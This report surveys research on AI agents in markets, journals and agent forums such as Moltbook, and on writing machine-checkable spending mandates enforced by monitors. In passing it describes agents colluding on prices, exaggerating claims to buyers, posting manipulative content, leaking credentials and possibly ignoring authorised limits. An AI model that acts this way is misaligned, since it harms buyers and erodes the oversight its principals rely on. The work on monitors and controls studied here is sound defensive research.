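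The example leaves out things that make collusion harder. A third shop could enter at $25, and buyers' agents would find it quickly. Easy search therefore pushes prices down, while fast reactions help keep them high. Which effect is stronger probably varies by market. Collusion also depends on the market's rules. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found that learning programs tended to collude in auctions where the winner pays its own bid, but not in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

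### When many traders run the same model

Suppose 1,000 people are choosing between two filters, and each has a 10% chance of picking the worse one. If they decide independently, about 100 of them get it wrong. Now suppose they all use the same model, which also gets 10% of such comparisons wrong but gives everyone the same answer. The average number of mistakes is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that nobody picks the worse filter and a 10% chance that everybody does. In that case, the better filter sells nothing, and the seller of the worse one can truthfully advertise it as the best-seller, which the next agents may count in its favour.

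Agents that run different models choose differently. In a test by Allouah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Models also set prices differently. According to *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), Opus 4.6 kept a detailed price list for individual customers and instructed itself not to change it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated on the few customers it was still losing.

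But one service can easily dominate, as Muse did in HUMAN Security's October count, and a change to a popular model can suddenly move a whole market. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top row, and market shares changed substantially even though the sellers had changed nothing.

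In financial markets, the main danger is that everyone sells at once. The best-known precedent is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators traced it partly to a fund that was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast-trading firms bought some of the contracts and began trading them with one another. At one point they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

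During the 2010 crash, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped prices recover. US regulators later required brokers to run automatic checks on orders before sending them to an exchange. Economists still disagree about how much each factor contributed to the crash, but it shows that programs which each follow a sensible-looking rule can push one another into extreme behaviour faster than people can step in. The programs involved were not copies of one another, so traders running the same model on the same news would be even more likely to move together.

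### Trading in batches

Stock exchanges also give an advantage to whoever comes first. Most handle orders one at a time, so when news changes what a share is worth, the first trader to react can buy at the old price. In a 2015 paper, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two investments that track the S&P 500, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one moved first, traders could profit until the other caught up. Between 2005 and 2011, competition shortened the typical opportunity from 97 to 7 thousandths of a second, but the profit per trade stayed about the same.

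Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carries out all the matching trades at a single price. Suppose that four buyers and four sellers of identical filters send these orders in the same interval:

| Highest price a buyer will pay | Lowest price a seller will take | Do both trade? |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $28 | Yes |
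| $37 | $31 | Yes |
| $34 | $33 | Yes |
| $30 | $38 | No |

At any price between $33 and $34, three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell. The exchange might pick $33.50, and all three pairs would trade at that price, regardless of who sent an order first. If the sellers had replied one at a time, the one asking $38 might have answered first. A buying agent with a $40 limit that takes the first acceptable offer would then have paid $38, which is $4.50 more.

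For identical goods, a batch auction should remove first-offer bias, because the exchange does the matching and the agent has no offers to choose between. Restaurants and second-hand bikes aren't identical, so the agent still has to compare offers. A platform could hold all offers until a deadline and then deliver them together in random order. That would probably help models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which treated the businesses in a list fairly evenly but readily accepted the first offer to arrive. A model that always picks the top of the list would still choose badly, although no seller could gain by replying faster. The interval would have to be long enough for slow sellers to reply, which might mean minutes instead of a tenth of a second.

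Random order gives sellers a new way to cheat. A seller that enters the batch under ten names gets ten chances at the top place, so the platform would also need to limit how many names each seller can use. Nobody seems to have tested batching as a cure for first-offer bias.

### Better agents or better rules

Batching changes the market's rules and leaves the agents as they are. Chen and colleagues argue that changing the rules gets too little attention. Researchers usually train an agent to do well in a given market and credit the agent with the result. But the market's rules determine what earns money, and therefore what the agent learns to do. If a market rewards speed, training will produce fast agents. Chen and colleagues want researchers to design the rules and the agents together and to judge the market as a whole.

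To test this, they simulated a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The traders bet on up to 60 questions, each about whether a particular dataset would come out within 12 days. Ten traders had strong agents, ten had weak agents and ten were slow traders, who acted in only 30% of the time steps. Under continuous trading, agents always acted before the slow traders. Under batch trading, all orders in a time step went through together at one price.

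Switching to batches turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a profit of 9.2. When there were no slow traders, batch and continuous trading gave the same results. Chen and colleagues also scored the whole market, mainly on how accurate its prices were. Designing all the market's functions together raised the score from 2.62 to 4.69, a gain of 79%. Nearly all of this gain seems to come from batch trading, because the same design with continuous trading scored only 2.53. The simulation favoured batches from the start, because the researchers assumed that agents act first under continuous trading.

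Claude Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 then read made-up news reports and forecast the answers. Batch trading again improved the market's score, in all six simulated worlds, but it no longer protected the slow traders, whose results got slightly worse. The value of a better agent depended instead on what the market paid its news monitor for. People with Sonnet earned 12.5 more on average than people with Haiku when the market paid only for new evidence, but 2.9 more when it paid for every report, including repeats of old news. The margin of error for the smaller difference included zero. The models' forecasting ability was the same under both rules, though six worlds are too few to put much weight on the exact figures.

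The opposing view is that developers should improve and certify agents and leave working institutions alone. Riemer and colleagues argue from their findings on collusion that agents should be certified before they make market decisions. Project Swap also supports this view, since an agent can't learn which books its principal likes from a new trading rule. In the study by Tang and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated only mildly after a single sentence was added asking sellers to claim only what their tools return. But a vendor writes its own agent's instructions, and a vendor that profits from exaggeration has no reason to include that sentence.

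Chen and colleagues reply that better agents can even make some markets worse, because of adverse selection. This happens when sellers know more than buyers about quality, so a given price attracts mostly the worse goods. Suppose five people each own a used bike, and the bikes are worth $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 to their owners. Each bike is worth 20% more to a buyer, but buyers can't tell the bikes apart. A naive buyer works out that the average bike is worth $72 to her and offers that much. Only the owners of the three worst bikes accept, and those bikes are worth $48 to her on average.

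An agent that reasons correctly anticipates this and considers offering $48. At that price, only the two worst bikes are for sale, and they are worth $36 on average. If the agent offers $36, only the worst bike is for sale, and it is worth $24. So the agent offers no more than $24, and one bike is sold instead of three. Better reasoning keeps buyers from overpaying, but two bikes stay with owners who value them less than a buyer would.

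A more intelligent buyer can't fix this, because the buyer lacks information. A rule can supply it, for example by requiring an inspection or a guarantee. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that a platform for data tools could show its own records of what each tool returns beside the seller's description. That would help buyers whatever model the seller uses.

Chen and colleagues accept that existing rules should stay wherever certified agents do well enough under them. They report that the first live agent marketplaces already combine the two approaches, testing agents and also setting rules on registration, request rates and failed deals. The case for redesigning rules still rests mostly on simulations, and none of the six tests that Chen and colleagues set for their own position has yet involved real people. These tests could be run in a sandbox economy, a market for agents with limited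 links to the ordinary one.

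## Can institutions built on human norms work for AI agents?

Agents have begun to join arrangements other than markets. Scientists review one another's papers without pay, forum members vote down spam, and villagers limit how many animals they put on a shared pasture. These arrangements work largely because people return favours, care about their reputations, follow professional norms and judge things for themselves.

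### What agents do to journals and commons

A researcher may need months to write a paper, so a journal that asks its authors to review now and then can find enough reviewers. An agent can write papers much faster, and its operator can run a hundred copies of it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) warns that scientific claims could then multiply without a matching increase in careful scrutiny.

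A journal's human reviewers have reputations to protect, because an editor who catches them doing careless work will remember it. If an AI agent writes a careless review, its operator can replace it with another agent under a new name. The agent also doesn't belong to a profession that trained it and can expel it, so the journal can't count on it to declare conflicts of interest.

Reviewers that share a model judge less independently, just as buyers that share one can all make the same mistake. If three reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a serious error and judge independently, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they are copies of one model, all three could miss it as much as 20% of the time, and the editor couldn't tell from their unanimous approval that they hadn't judged independently.

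Copying causes a similar problem for commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can sustain cooperation over shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals through rules on membership, monitoring, penalties and settling disputes. In one Swiss village, farmers could send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed through the winter. That rule works because farmers can't copy their cows. If operators shared a pool of computing time and each agent could use one hour a day, an operator could claim a hundred hours by starting a hundred agents, so the limit would have to apply to each operator instead.

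### Seven principles

Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions made up of agents, drawing on Ostrom's work and on research into how groups arrive at reliable knowledge. The table applies the principles to a scientific journal.

| Principle | What it could mean for a journal |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators have to review papers in order to submit their own |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their role only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
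| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound, and a separate process decides how much attention it deserves |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, use different models |
| Criticism and correction | Agents earn rewards for replications and challenges, and a published claim can lose its standing |
| Human direction | People set the research goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
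| Learning and adaptation | The journal compares its rules with alternatives and revises them |

Some of these principles can conflict. For example, a public record of every decision makes it easier to hold editors to account, but agents could also use it to coordinate in ways nobody authorised.

### A journal that charges in reviews

Törnberg's first principle leads to a scheme called evaluate-to-publish. Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and spend them to submit papers. The number of credits a submission requires depends on how much evaluation it needs.

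Törnberg doesn't suggest specific credit amounts. Suppose each paper needs three reviews and one editorial decision, and each of these earns one credit. A submission would then require four credits.

| Operator | Reviews | Editorial decisions | Papers submitted | Change in credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Frequent reviewer | 10 | 2 | 1 | +8 |
| Mass producer | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

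The mass producer may have 100 papers ready, but it can submit only five until it reviews more, and it would need 400 credits to submit them all. Operators have to do as much reviewing as their papers require, however fast their agents write.

The scheme is hard to start because nobody can earn credits until someone submits a paper. The journal could give each new operator four free credits, but an operator with 100 false names could then submit 100 papers without reviewing anything. The journal would need to verify operators before giving them credits.

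Shallow reviews are a bigger threat. Suppose a careful review costs $5 in computing and a shallow one costs 10 cents. If the journal accepts both, the cost of earning a submission falls from $20 to 40 cents, and the credits do little to limit submissions. Törnberg suggests the journal could review the reviews. If it checked 10% of them and always recognised the shallow ones, it would have to take away ten credits for each one it caught, including the credit just earned, to make shallow reviewing unprofitable. Those credits are worth $50, so the expected loss per shallow review would be $5, slightly more than the $4.90 saved. But these checks also take work, and an operator that can return under a new name can escape the penalty.

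Operators could also collude. Suppose four of them each submit one paper, review the other three and act as editor for one. Each spends four credits and earns four, so the group can publish worthless papers indefinitely. Random assignment would make this much harder. If the four were among 100 eligible reviewers, the chance that a member's paper went to the other three would be about 1 in 157,000. If the group registered enough names to make up half of a large pool, the chance that all three reviewers belonged to the group would be about one in eight.

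### MoltJournal

Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal that implements the first five principles in the table and accepts work from research agents through an API. It records which model produced each contribution but holds a persistent operator responsible. Its rules are in a versioned file that programs can read, and a public log records activities and decisions. An outsider could therefore check whether an editor followed the rules in force at the time.

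Törnberg, who designed and runs MoltJournal, reports no results from it. The journal shows that the principles can be implemented in software, but it does not yet show that credits produce better reviews or that appeals correct biased editors.

ClawdLab, another research platform for agents, relies less on agreement among reviewers. It is designed to check evidence with outside tools (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026, *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*). This should work well for a calculation that a program can rerun, but less well for judging whether an experiment measured the right thing.

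Törnberg proposes testing which rules work by comparing groups of agents that have the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. One group might have to review in order to publish while another reviews voluntarily, and researchers could count the planted errors each group missed. They would also need to check whether the agents kept to their authorised goals, because a group could produce better science while ignoring its limits. Such experiments are difficult with people because human institutions differ in their members and history as well as their rules.

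Törnberg treats findings about human institutions as hypotheses about agents until there are results. Agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways or develop working habits that the rules didn't anticipate, as OpenAI's agents did during an evaluation in July 2026.

### What happened on Moltbook

The largest body of evidence so far comes from Moltbook, a forum for agents that opened in January 2026. It copies Reddit's design, with posts, comments, votes and communities for particular topics. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 4.2 million posts by 185,000 active agents up to early October. The number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 soon after launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that.

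Agents on Moltbook rarely returned each other's attention. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found that only 3.3% of links between agents in the first 40 days went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the original author never joined in. The true share of two-way links may be higher because the data left out some replies in deep threads.

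Votes did little to filter out bad material either. The ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a post's upvotes and its length or use of links, although length and links are crude measures of quality.

Other studies disagree about whether agents respond to social feedback. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and objected when others broke a community's norms. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that feedback barely changed agents' behaviour.

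Moltbook's written instructions may have mattered more than its votes. Agents regularly download a checklist from the site and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after changes to the site's instructions and concluded that hard limits worked while general advice did not, but their evidence is mixed. After Moltbook limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day, average first-day activity fell from 33 actions to 4. The limit can't explain all of that drop, because comments fell to less than one per agent, far below the 20 allowed, while posts still averaged 3.6, above the limit of 3.

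Another change added a written instruction for agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. Written advice alone can apparently work when it is part of the checklist. The same revision included an instruction to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% in the first few days. A journal for agents should not rely on written instructions for its credit system, and its server should refuse a submission when the operator has too few credits.

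### How much of it people steered

People influenced Moltbook even when they weren't writing the posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners specify these in detail, while others leave the agent more freedom.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how often people intervened more directly. Because agents check the site on a schedule, Li expected an agent left alone to post at regular intervals and one prompted by a person to post irregularly. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted very irregularly and the rest were in between. Li also traced six widely noticed themes, including a crustacean-themed religion and manifestos against humanity, and found that none of them started with a clearly regular account.

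Timing is a weak guide to who was in control, though. Li could not test the method on accounts known to be autonomous or steered by people, and Moltbook changed the recommended check-in time from every few hours to every 30 minutes during the study. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-running accounts posted or commented irregularly, often in bursts too fast for a person, so automated accounts can post irregularly too.

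*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours. This suggests that people triggered many of the posts, but some agents may also have run on computers that their owners switched off at night.

Even the number of people involved is uncertain. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to Moltbook agents, almost all linked to one agent each. These findings may be compatible, since one person can open many X accounts and more people may have joined after Wiz's investigation. Moltbook is better evidence of how agents behave when people configure and sometimes prompt them than of what agents would do if left alone.

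### Putting a boundary around agents

Trying out new institutions on agents that handle real money or private data could harm people outside the trial. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses how the boundary around a sandbox economy might limit that harm. The economy's permeability is how freely events inside it affect the human economy, and vice versa. People can design such an economy, or it can emerge as they adopt agents. If it emerges with no effective boundary, it amounts to agents taking part in the ordinary economy.

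In one example, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way, and the other pays it in a currency made for agents. The assistant that gave way can spend this currency on a request that matters more to its user. If nobody can exchange the currency for dollars, people might lose some bookings if its value collapses, but not their savings.

The same boundary makes the economy less useful. Tomašev and colleagues write that a fully sealed sandbox "would be useless", because agents eventually have to deal with hotels, shops and people. One compromise is to limit how much money users can exchange across the boundary. If 10,000 users could each convert at most $20 a day, no more than $200,000 a day could cross that way. But a limit on money doesn't stop other effects, such as leaks of private information. Brach and colleagues found that agents had posted passwords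 and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets on Moltbook, where anyone could read them.

No single company or government controls how permeable the agent economy is. A company that keeps its agents inside a sandbox may lose business to competitors that don't, so Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by default. A trial journal is easier to isolate than a market, because its agents can review papers with planted errors without anyone outside relying on the results. But a sealed trial would reveal little about how operators behave when publication brings them money or prestige, which gives them more reason to cheat.

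## How can limits on an agent be stated so that a machine can check them?

A sandbox limits what a whole population of agents can do to the outside world. Most principals have the smaller problem of getting one agent to do one job in the ordinary economy and nothing else. Suppose an office manager tells her agent to "buy ten good office chairs, don't overspend, and use a reputable seller". A human assistant would know roughly what she meant and would ask if unsure, but a program that has to approve or refuse each payment needs more exact instructions.

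### From an instruction to a mandate

The manager can turn her instruction into a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do in a form that others can check. To do this, she decides what each phrase of the instruction should mean for this purchase.

| In the instruction | What she decides | Field in the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| "ten" | Ten in total, not ten per order | Quantity: at most 10 |
| "office chairs" | The seller's category will do | Category: office chair |
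| "good" | A long warranty suggests quality | Warranty: at least 5 years |
| "don't overspend" | $250 a chair, including delivery and tax | Total budget: $2,500 |
| "a reputable seller" | Three shops she has used before | Sellers: Northgate, Deskline, Harlow |
| Not mentioned | The job should end before the holidays | Expires: 18 December 2026 |
| Not mentioned | She wants to see large payments first | Her approval: any payment over $1,500 |

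The budget has to be a single total, because separate limits for each shop would add up, as they did for the three sub-agents buying filters. When each payee in a mandate has a separate budget, the payments company Dakota lets a customer add another payee only if the mandate also has an overall ceiling.

Real mandate formats have similar fields. AP2's *Payment Mandate* can limit the total budget, the size of a payment, the payees and how many times an agent may reuse the mandate, and can include an expiry time. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* can limit the merchants and items. Neither has a standard constraint for "good". Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* checks the amount, payee and merchant when the agent buys, but treats the product's name, brand, colour and size as background information, so a description that mentions black chairs wouldn't by itself stop the agent from buying red ones.

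### The condition, and three purchases

The checkable part of the mandate is a condition on the purchase the agent wants to make and the history of what it has already bought:

```
allow(purchase, history) if and only if

      purchase.category = office chair
  and purchase.warranty ≥ 5 years
  and purchase.seller is Northgate, Deskline or Harlow
  and chairs_bought(history) + purchase.quantity ≤ 10
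  and spent(history) + purchase.total ≤ $2,500
  and purchase.date ≤ 18 December 2026
  and (purchase.total ≤ $1,500 or the manager approved it)
```

Suppose the agent tries to make these purchases in order, all before the expiry date and all with a five-year warranty.

| Purchase | Chairs so far, if allowed | Spent so far, if allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six chairs from Northgate for $1,320 | 6 | $1,320 | Allowed |
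| Four chairs from Deskline for $1,240 | 10 | $2,560 | Refused |
| Four chairs from Harlow for $480 | 10 | $1,800 | Allowed |

The $1,240 Deskline order is under both limits on its own, but it fails because the agent has already spent $1,320.

The Harlow order passes every test, but the chairs are for children. Harlow lists them under office chairs because they go with a desk. The manager could add a minimum seat height, but the next order might be wrong in a different way, such as adult chairs that don't arrive until March.

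The approval rule also fails when an order is split. Ten chairs at $240 need her approval as one order of $2,400, but not as two orders of $1,200. She can fix this by applying the $1,500 threshold to the running total instead of to each payment. The Harlow order would then have needed her approval, and she might have noticed the size of the chairs.

### What a monitor can and can't enforce

A mandate has no effect until some component checks each action against it. The simplest such component is a monitor, which watches the agent's steps and stops the agent before it takes a forbidden one. Schneider (2000) worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce in *Enforceable Security Policies*.

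Call the sequence of steps that an agent takes a run, and write OK(r) if the rule accepts run r. A monitor can enforce the rule only if it meets three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
2. Nothing that happens later can redeem a bad run. If OK(r) is false, then OK(r followed by s) is false for every continuation s.
3. A bad run goes bad at a definite step. If OK(r) is false, then OK(the first i steps of r) is false for some number i.

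Rules that meet all three are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. The $2,500 limit is one. If the agent spends $2,560, one particular payment has broken the limit, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change that.

Schneider describes such rules with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a list of the steps it accepts in each state. For "no payment after the budget is spent", it could look like this:

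| Current state | Agent's next step | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Money left | Anything except a payment | Money left |
| Money left | A payment smaller than the amount left | Money left |
| Money left | A payment equal to the amount left | Budget spent |
| Budget spent | Anything except a payment | Budget spent |

The automaton starts in the "money left" state and tracks the amount. The table has no row for a payment larger than the amount left, or for any payment once the budget is spent, so the monitor stops the agent if it tries either. The monitor could instead refuse the payment and let the agent try something else. Schneider points out that this option doesn't change which rules are enforceable.

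The manager also wants the chairs to arrive, and no monitor of this kind can guarantee that. If they haven't come by Tuesday, they may still come on Wednesday, so there is no step at which the rule "the chairs eventually arrive" definitely fails. A 30-day deadline would make the failure definite, but the monitor couldn't prevent it, because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider gives a similar example from online trade. Once a seller has taken a payment, a monitor can stop it from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

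A component that can take actions of its own has more options. For example, it could hold the payment and return it to the manager if the chairs don't arrive by 15 January, though she still wouldn't have any chairs.

Some rules about secrets fail the first condition. Suppose the manager doesn't want sellers to work out her budget. Nobody can tell from one negotiation whether the agent's offers revealed it, because that depends on whether the agent would have made different offers with a different budget. A monitor could enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages to sellers once the agent has read the budget. That would protect the budget but also block harmless messages, and the agent could hardly bargain.

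Even an enforceable rule depends on a complete definition of the steps it covers. The budget automaton has to recognise every way of spending money, including buying on invoice, using a stored gift card and starting a free trial that turns into a subscription. Schneider makes the same point about a rule against sending messages after reading a file. Someone has to find every way a program can send a message, and some may be deep inside the system.

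### What to do with "good" and "reputable"

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of an agent's policy ordinary code can enforce. The researchers examined 126 requirements for customer service agents, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records, and judged that code could enforce 93 of them (74%). All but five of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other 33 requirements mostly concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation or common sense.

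The share would probably be lower for instructions like the office manager's, because Hong and colleagues deliberately chose policies with precise rules. Such policies are rare, so they had to use a model to write most of the medical one. They also reviewed 80 tests of agents' safety and security and found that 61% gave the agent no rules. Another 24% gave it only general aims, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

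The manager could replace a word like "reputable" with measurable requirements, such as an average of 4.5 stars from at least 500 buyers and three years of trading. A program can check these with little computation and will give the same answer every time. But a dishonest seller can buy fake reviews or take over an old company's name, and a good shop that opened last year would fail. Her list of three shops is harder to manipulate, because a seller can't add itself, but she had to judge the shops herself and the list will go out of date.

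A substitute rule can also fail to serve the purpose of the original. Hong and colleagues discuss a customer service policy that forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could easily block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but then a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing.

The other way is to let a model judge. It could read a shop's reviews and notice that all 500 appeared in the same week. But it can be wrong, and it may give a different answer next time. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) asked models which parts of a financial dashboard a user was referring to, and ran each model five times. GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of the samples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%. Each sample required several decisions, so a single yes-or-no question about a seller would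 probably produce fewer changes. A seller could also write its page to sway the judge, much as sellers rewrote their tool descriptions in the study by Tang and colleagues.

Mazza and Levi combine the two approaches. In their system, a strong model splits a policy into narrow questions for a small model to answer, then writes code that combines the answers. "Reputable" might become "Does the shop give a postal address?" and "Does this review complain that the goods never came?", with code to count the complaints. On the dashboard task, two small or mid-sized open models that ran these programs changed their answers on only 5% to 7% of samples.

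The gain in accuracy from splitting a policy depends on the model. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, scored between 38% and 60% on four tasks when it received the whole policy, and between 78% and 87% when the policy was split. But GPT-5.5 scored between 82% and 94% with the whole policy. Splitting a policy therefore seems to make checks cheaper and more consistent, but not clearly more accurate than a leading model's checks on the whole policy.

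I think the manager should add a judge as one more condition, joined to the others by "and". The judge could then block a good shop or let a bad one through, but its mistakes could not raise the budget or extend the expiry date.

### Having a model write the rules

Few office managers will write logical conditions, so a model will probably write them from the managers' instructions. The conditions may look right but not mean what the manager intended.

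*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music app whose policy is that band members may download any track. A model could record each user's role and let anyone with the role "band member" download, but then a member of any band could download this band's unreleased album. Later checks would not reveal the mistake, because they would all use the same field. A model could make a similar mistake in the chair mandate by recording the marketplace as the "seller", which would let any trader on an approved marketplace pass.

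One system writes policies in Cedar, a language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. A model proposes the policy's vocabulary and conditions in small pieces, and a person or another model approves each one. The system combines the approved pieces into a target. A model then writes the full policy, and a logic tool looks for any request on which the policy falls outside the target. If the tool finds one, the model gets it as a counterexample and tries again.

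Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 requirements for which they already had a correct policy. The system's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 89.0% of cases and was wrong or missing in the rest. When the same model wrote the policy directly, it matched in 66.0% of cases. A model had produced the requirements by putting complete specifications into ordinary English, so they probably left out less than real instructions would.

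A machine can confirm that a rule is valid code without confirming that it is the right rule. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports on an agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% also kept the original meaning. Purchasing rules differ from mathematical statements, but a mandate that names the wrong seller would also pass a format check.

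A translator can avoid dangerous mistakes by being strict, but this has a downside. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes an Amazon service that turns a company's policy into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against it. In the strictest setting, three models translate each answer separately and their translations have to agree. The table compares this setting with three model judges that also had to agree.

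| | Invalid answers wrongly approved | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into logic | 10 of 558 | 169 of 1,131 |
| Model judges | 30 of 558 | 366 of 1,131 |

Translation into logic let through a third as many bad answers, but it failed to confirm 85% of the good ones. That might suit a bank whose staff can review the answers it doesn't confirm. An agent that buys office supplies might save its manager little work if she had to review 85% of its acceptable purchases.

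Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, found the same trade-off when they automatically translated the medical policy from the study by Hong and colleagues. Hong and colleagues had coded 23 of the policy's 88 rules by hand, and the automatic translation covered more. But when Mondl and colleagues applied it to recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks under the hand-coded checks, it blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

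Many of those runs did break the policy, for example by changing a record without asking for confirmation. A live agent could have asked after the first refusal, but these runs were recordings, so the result doesn't show whether an agent could work under these rules. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether the agent remained useful. A monitor that refuses every action enforces every safety property, but it also stops the agent from completing any task. Hong and colleagues did measure usefulness and found that their hand-coded checks left task completion the same or improved it, possibly because a refusal gives the agent a chance to correct itself.

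The choice of language also limits which rules a model can write. Cedar evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones, so another program would have to supply the $1,320 that the agent has already spent. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a language for rules about the order of an agent's actions. Its system followed the rules in every test, and models could draft them from ordinary text. This shows only that the agent obeyed the rules as written. *LeanGuard* (2026) checks each tool call against a policy and the agent's history, and its guarantees likewise hold only relative to the formal rules and trusted inputs.

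Someone therefore has to check the rules against the intention behind them, which people do poorly without help. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), people reviewed changes to access policies. On the hardest part, they were right 39% of the time without the tool being tested and 93% of the time when it described in plain language which requests the policy allowed.

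*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, proposes a check that doesn't need a reviewer. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a program tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, something went wrong, but the translation may be wrong even if they match, because the model could carry the same mistake through every step. The manager would probably learn more from seeing a few sample purchases that her mandate allows, especially if one is for children's chairs.

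### Who decides what the mandate leaves out

Sample purchases reveal some gaps in a mandate, but no mandate covers everything. Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. Oliver Hart and John Moore, in work published from the late 1980s, started from the fact that people can't foresee every event, and that writing down even the events they can foresee is costly. Every real contract is therefore incomplete, and the outcome in the cases it leaves out depends on who has the right to decide them. Economists call that right a residual right of control. It usually belongs to the asset's owner, so a factory's owner decides how to use the machines when the contract doesn't specify.

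Suppose the approved chairs sell out and Deskline offers refurbished ones at half price with the same warranty. The mandate doesn't mention refurbished goods, but the condition above lets the agent decide whether to buy them. If the mandate instead listed the exact models it allows, the agent would have to ask the manager to decide.

A mandate should state whether its list of permitted cases is complete, because a rule-writer can easily make this choice by accident. When a document leaves this unclear, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to clarify it. If the list is complete, the policy must refuse everything else. If it isn't, the final policy may allow or refuse cases that the document neither permits nor forbids, depending on how the model writes it.

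If the manager keeps the decision, someone has to wait for her. The mandate could name a deputy, set a time limit for answers and state what happens if nobody replies. The sensible default for a purchase is not to buy, but an agent that runs a building's heating in January could do more harm by doing nothing than by acting without approval.

Hart and Moore were particularly interested in how the right to decide affects people's willingness to invest. A workshop that makes chairs to order will hesitate to cut the wood if the manager buying them can cancel until the day of delivery. She gives up some control if her mandate fixes a date after which she can't cancel, but she may get a better price. If the two sides still disagree, a court can decide what the terms leave open. Blycha and colleagues want programs to apply some legal clauses when an agent acts.

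### Granting a few powers instead of listing every forbidden act

The manager could never finish a list of everything her agent must not do. She might forbid it to buy desks, take out a loan, sign up for a subscription or send anyone the firm's customer list, but it could still come up with a harmful act that she hadn't thought of.

It is often easier to start with no permissions and add the ones the job needs. The agent has to search three shops' catalogues, spend up to $2,500 at those shops by 18 December, and send messages to the manager. If its software offers 200 tools and these jobs need four, the manager has to approve four tools instead of banning 196. When a developer adds another tool next month, the agent can't use it until someone grants it. Cedar works this way by default, refusing a request unless at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

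The underlying idea is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under it, each program or user gets only the access it needs for its task. Many writers on agents call it least authority. Schneider adds that rules about a particular application can define what is needed more precisely than an operating system can. For example, a shopping application can decide whether an agent may order an eleventh chair, which is a finer limit than an operating system's decision about whether a program may use the network at all.

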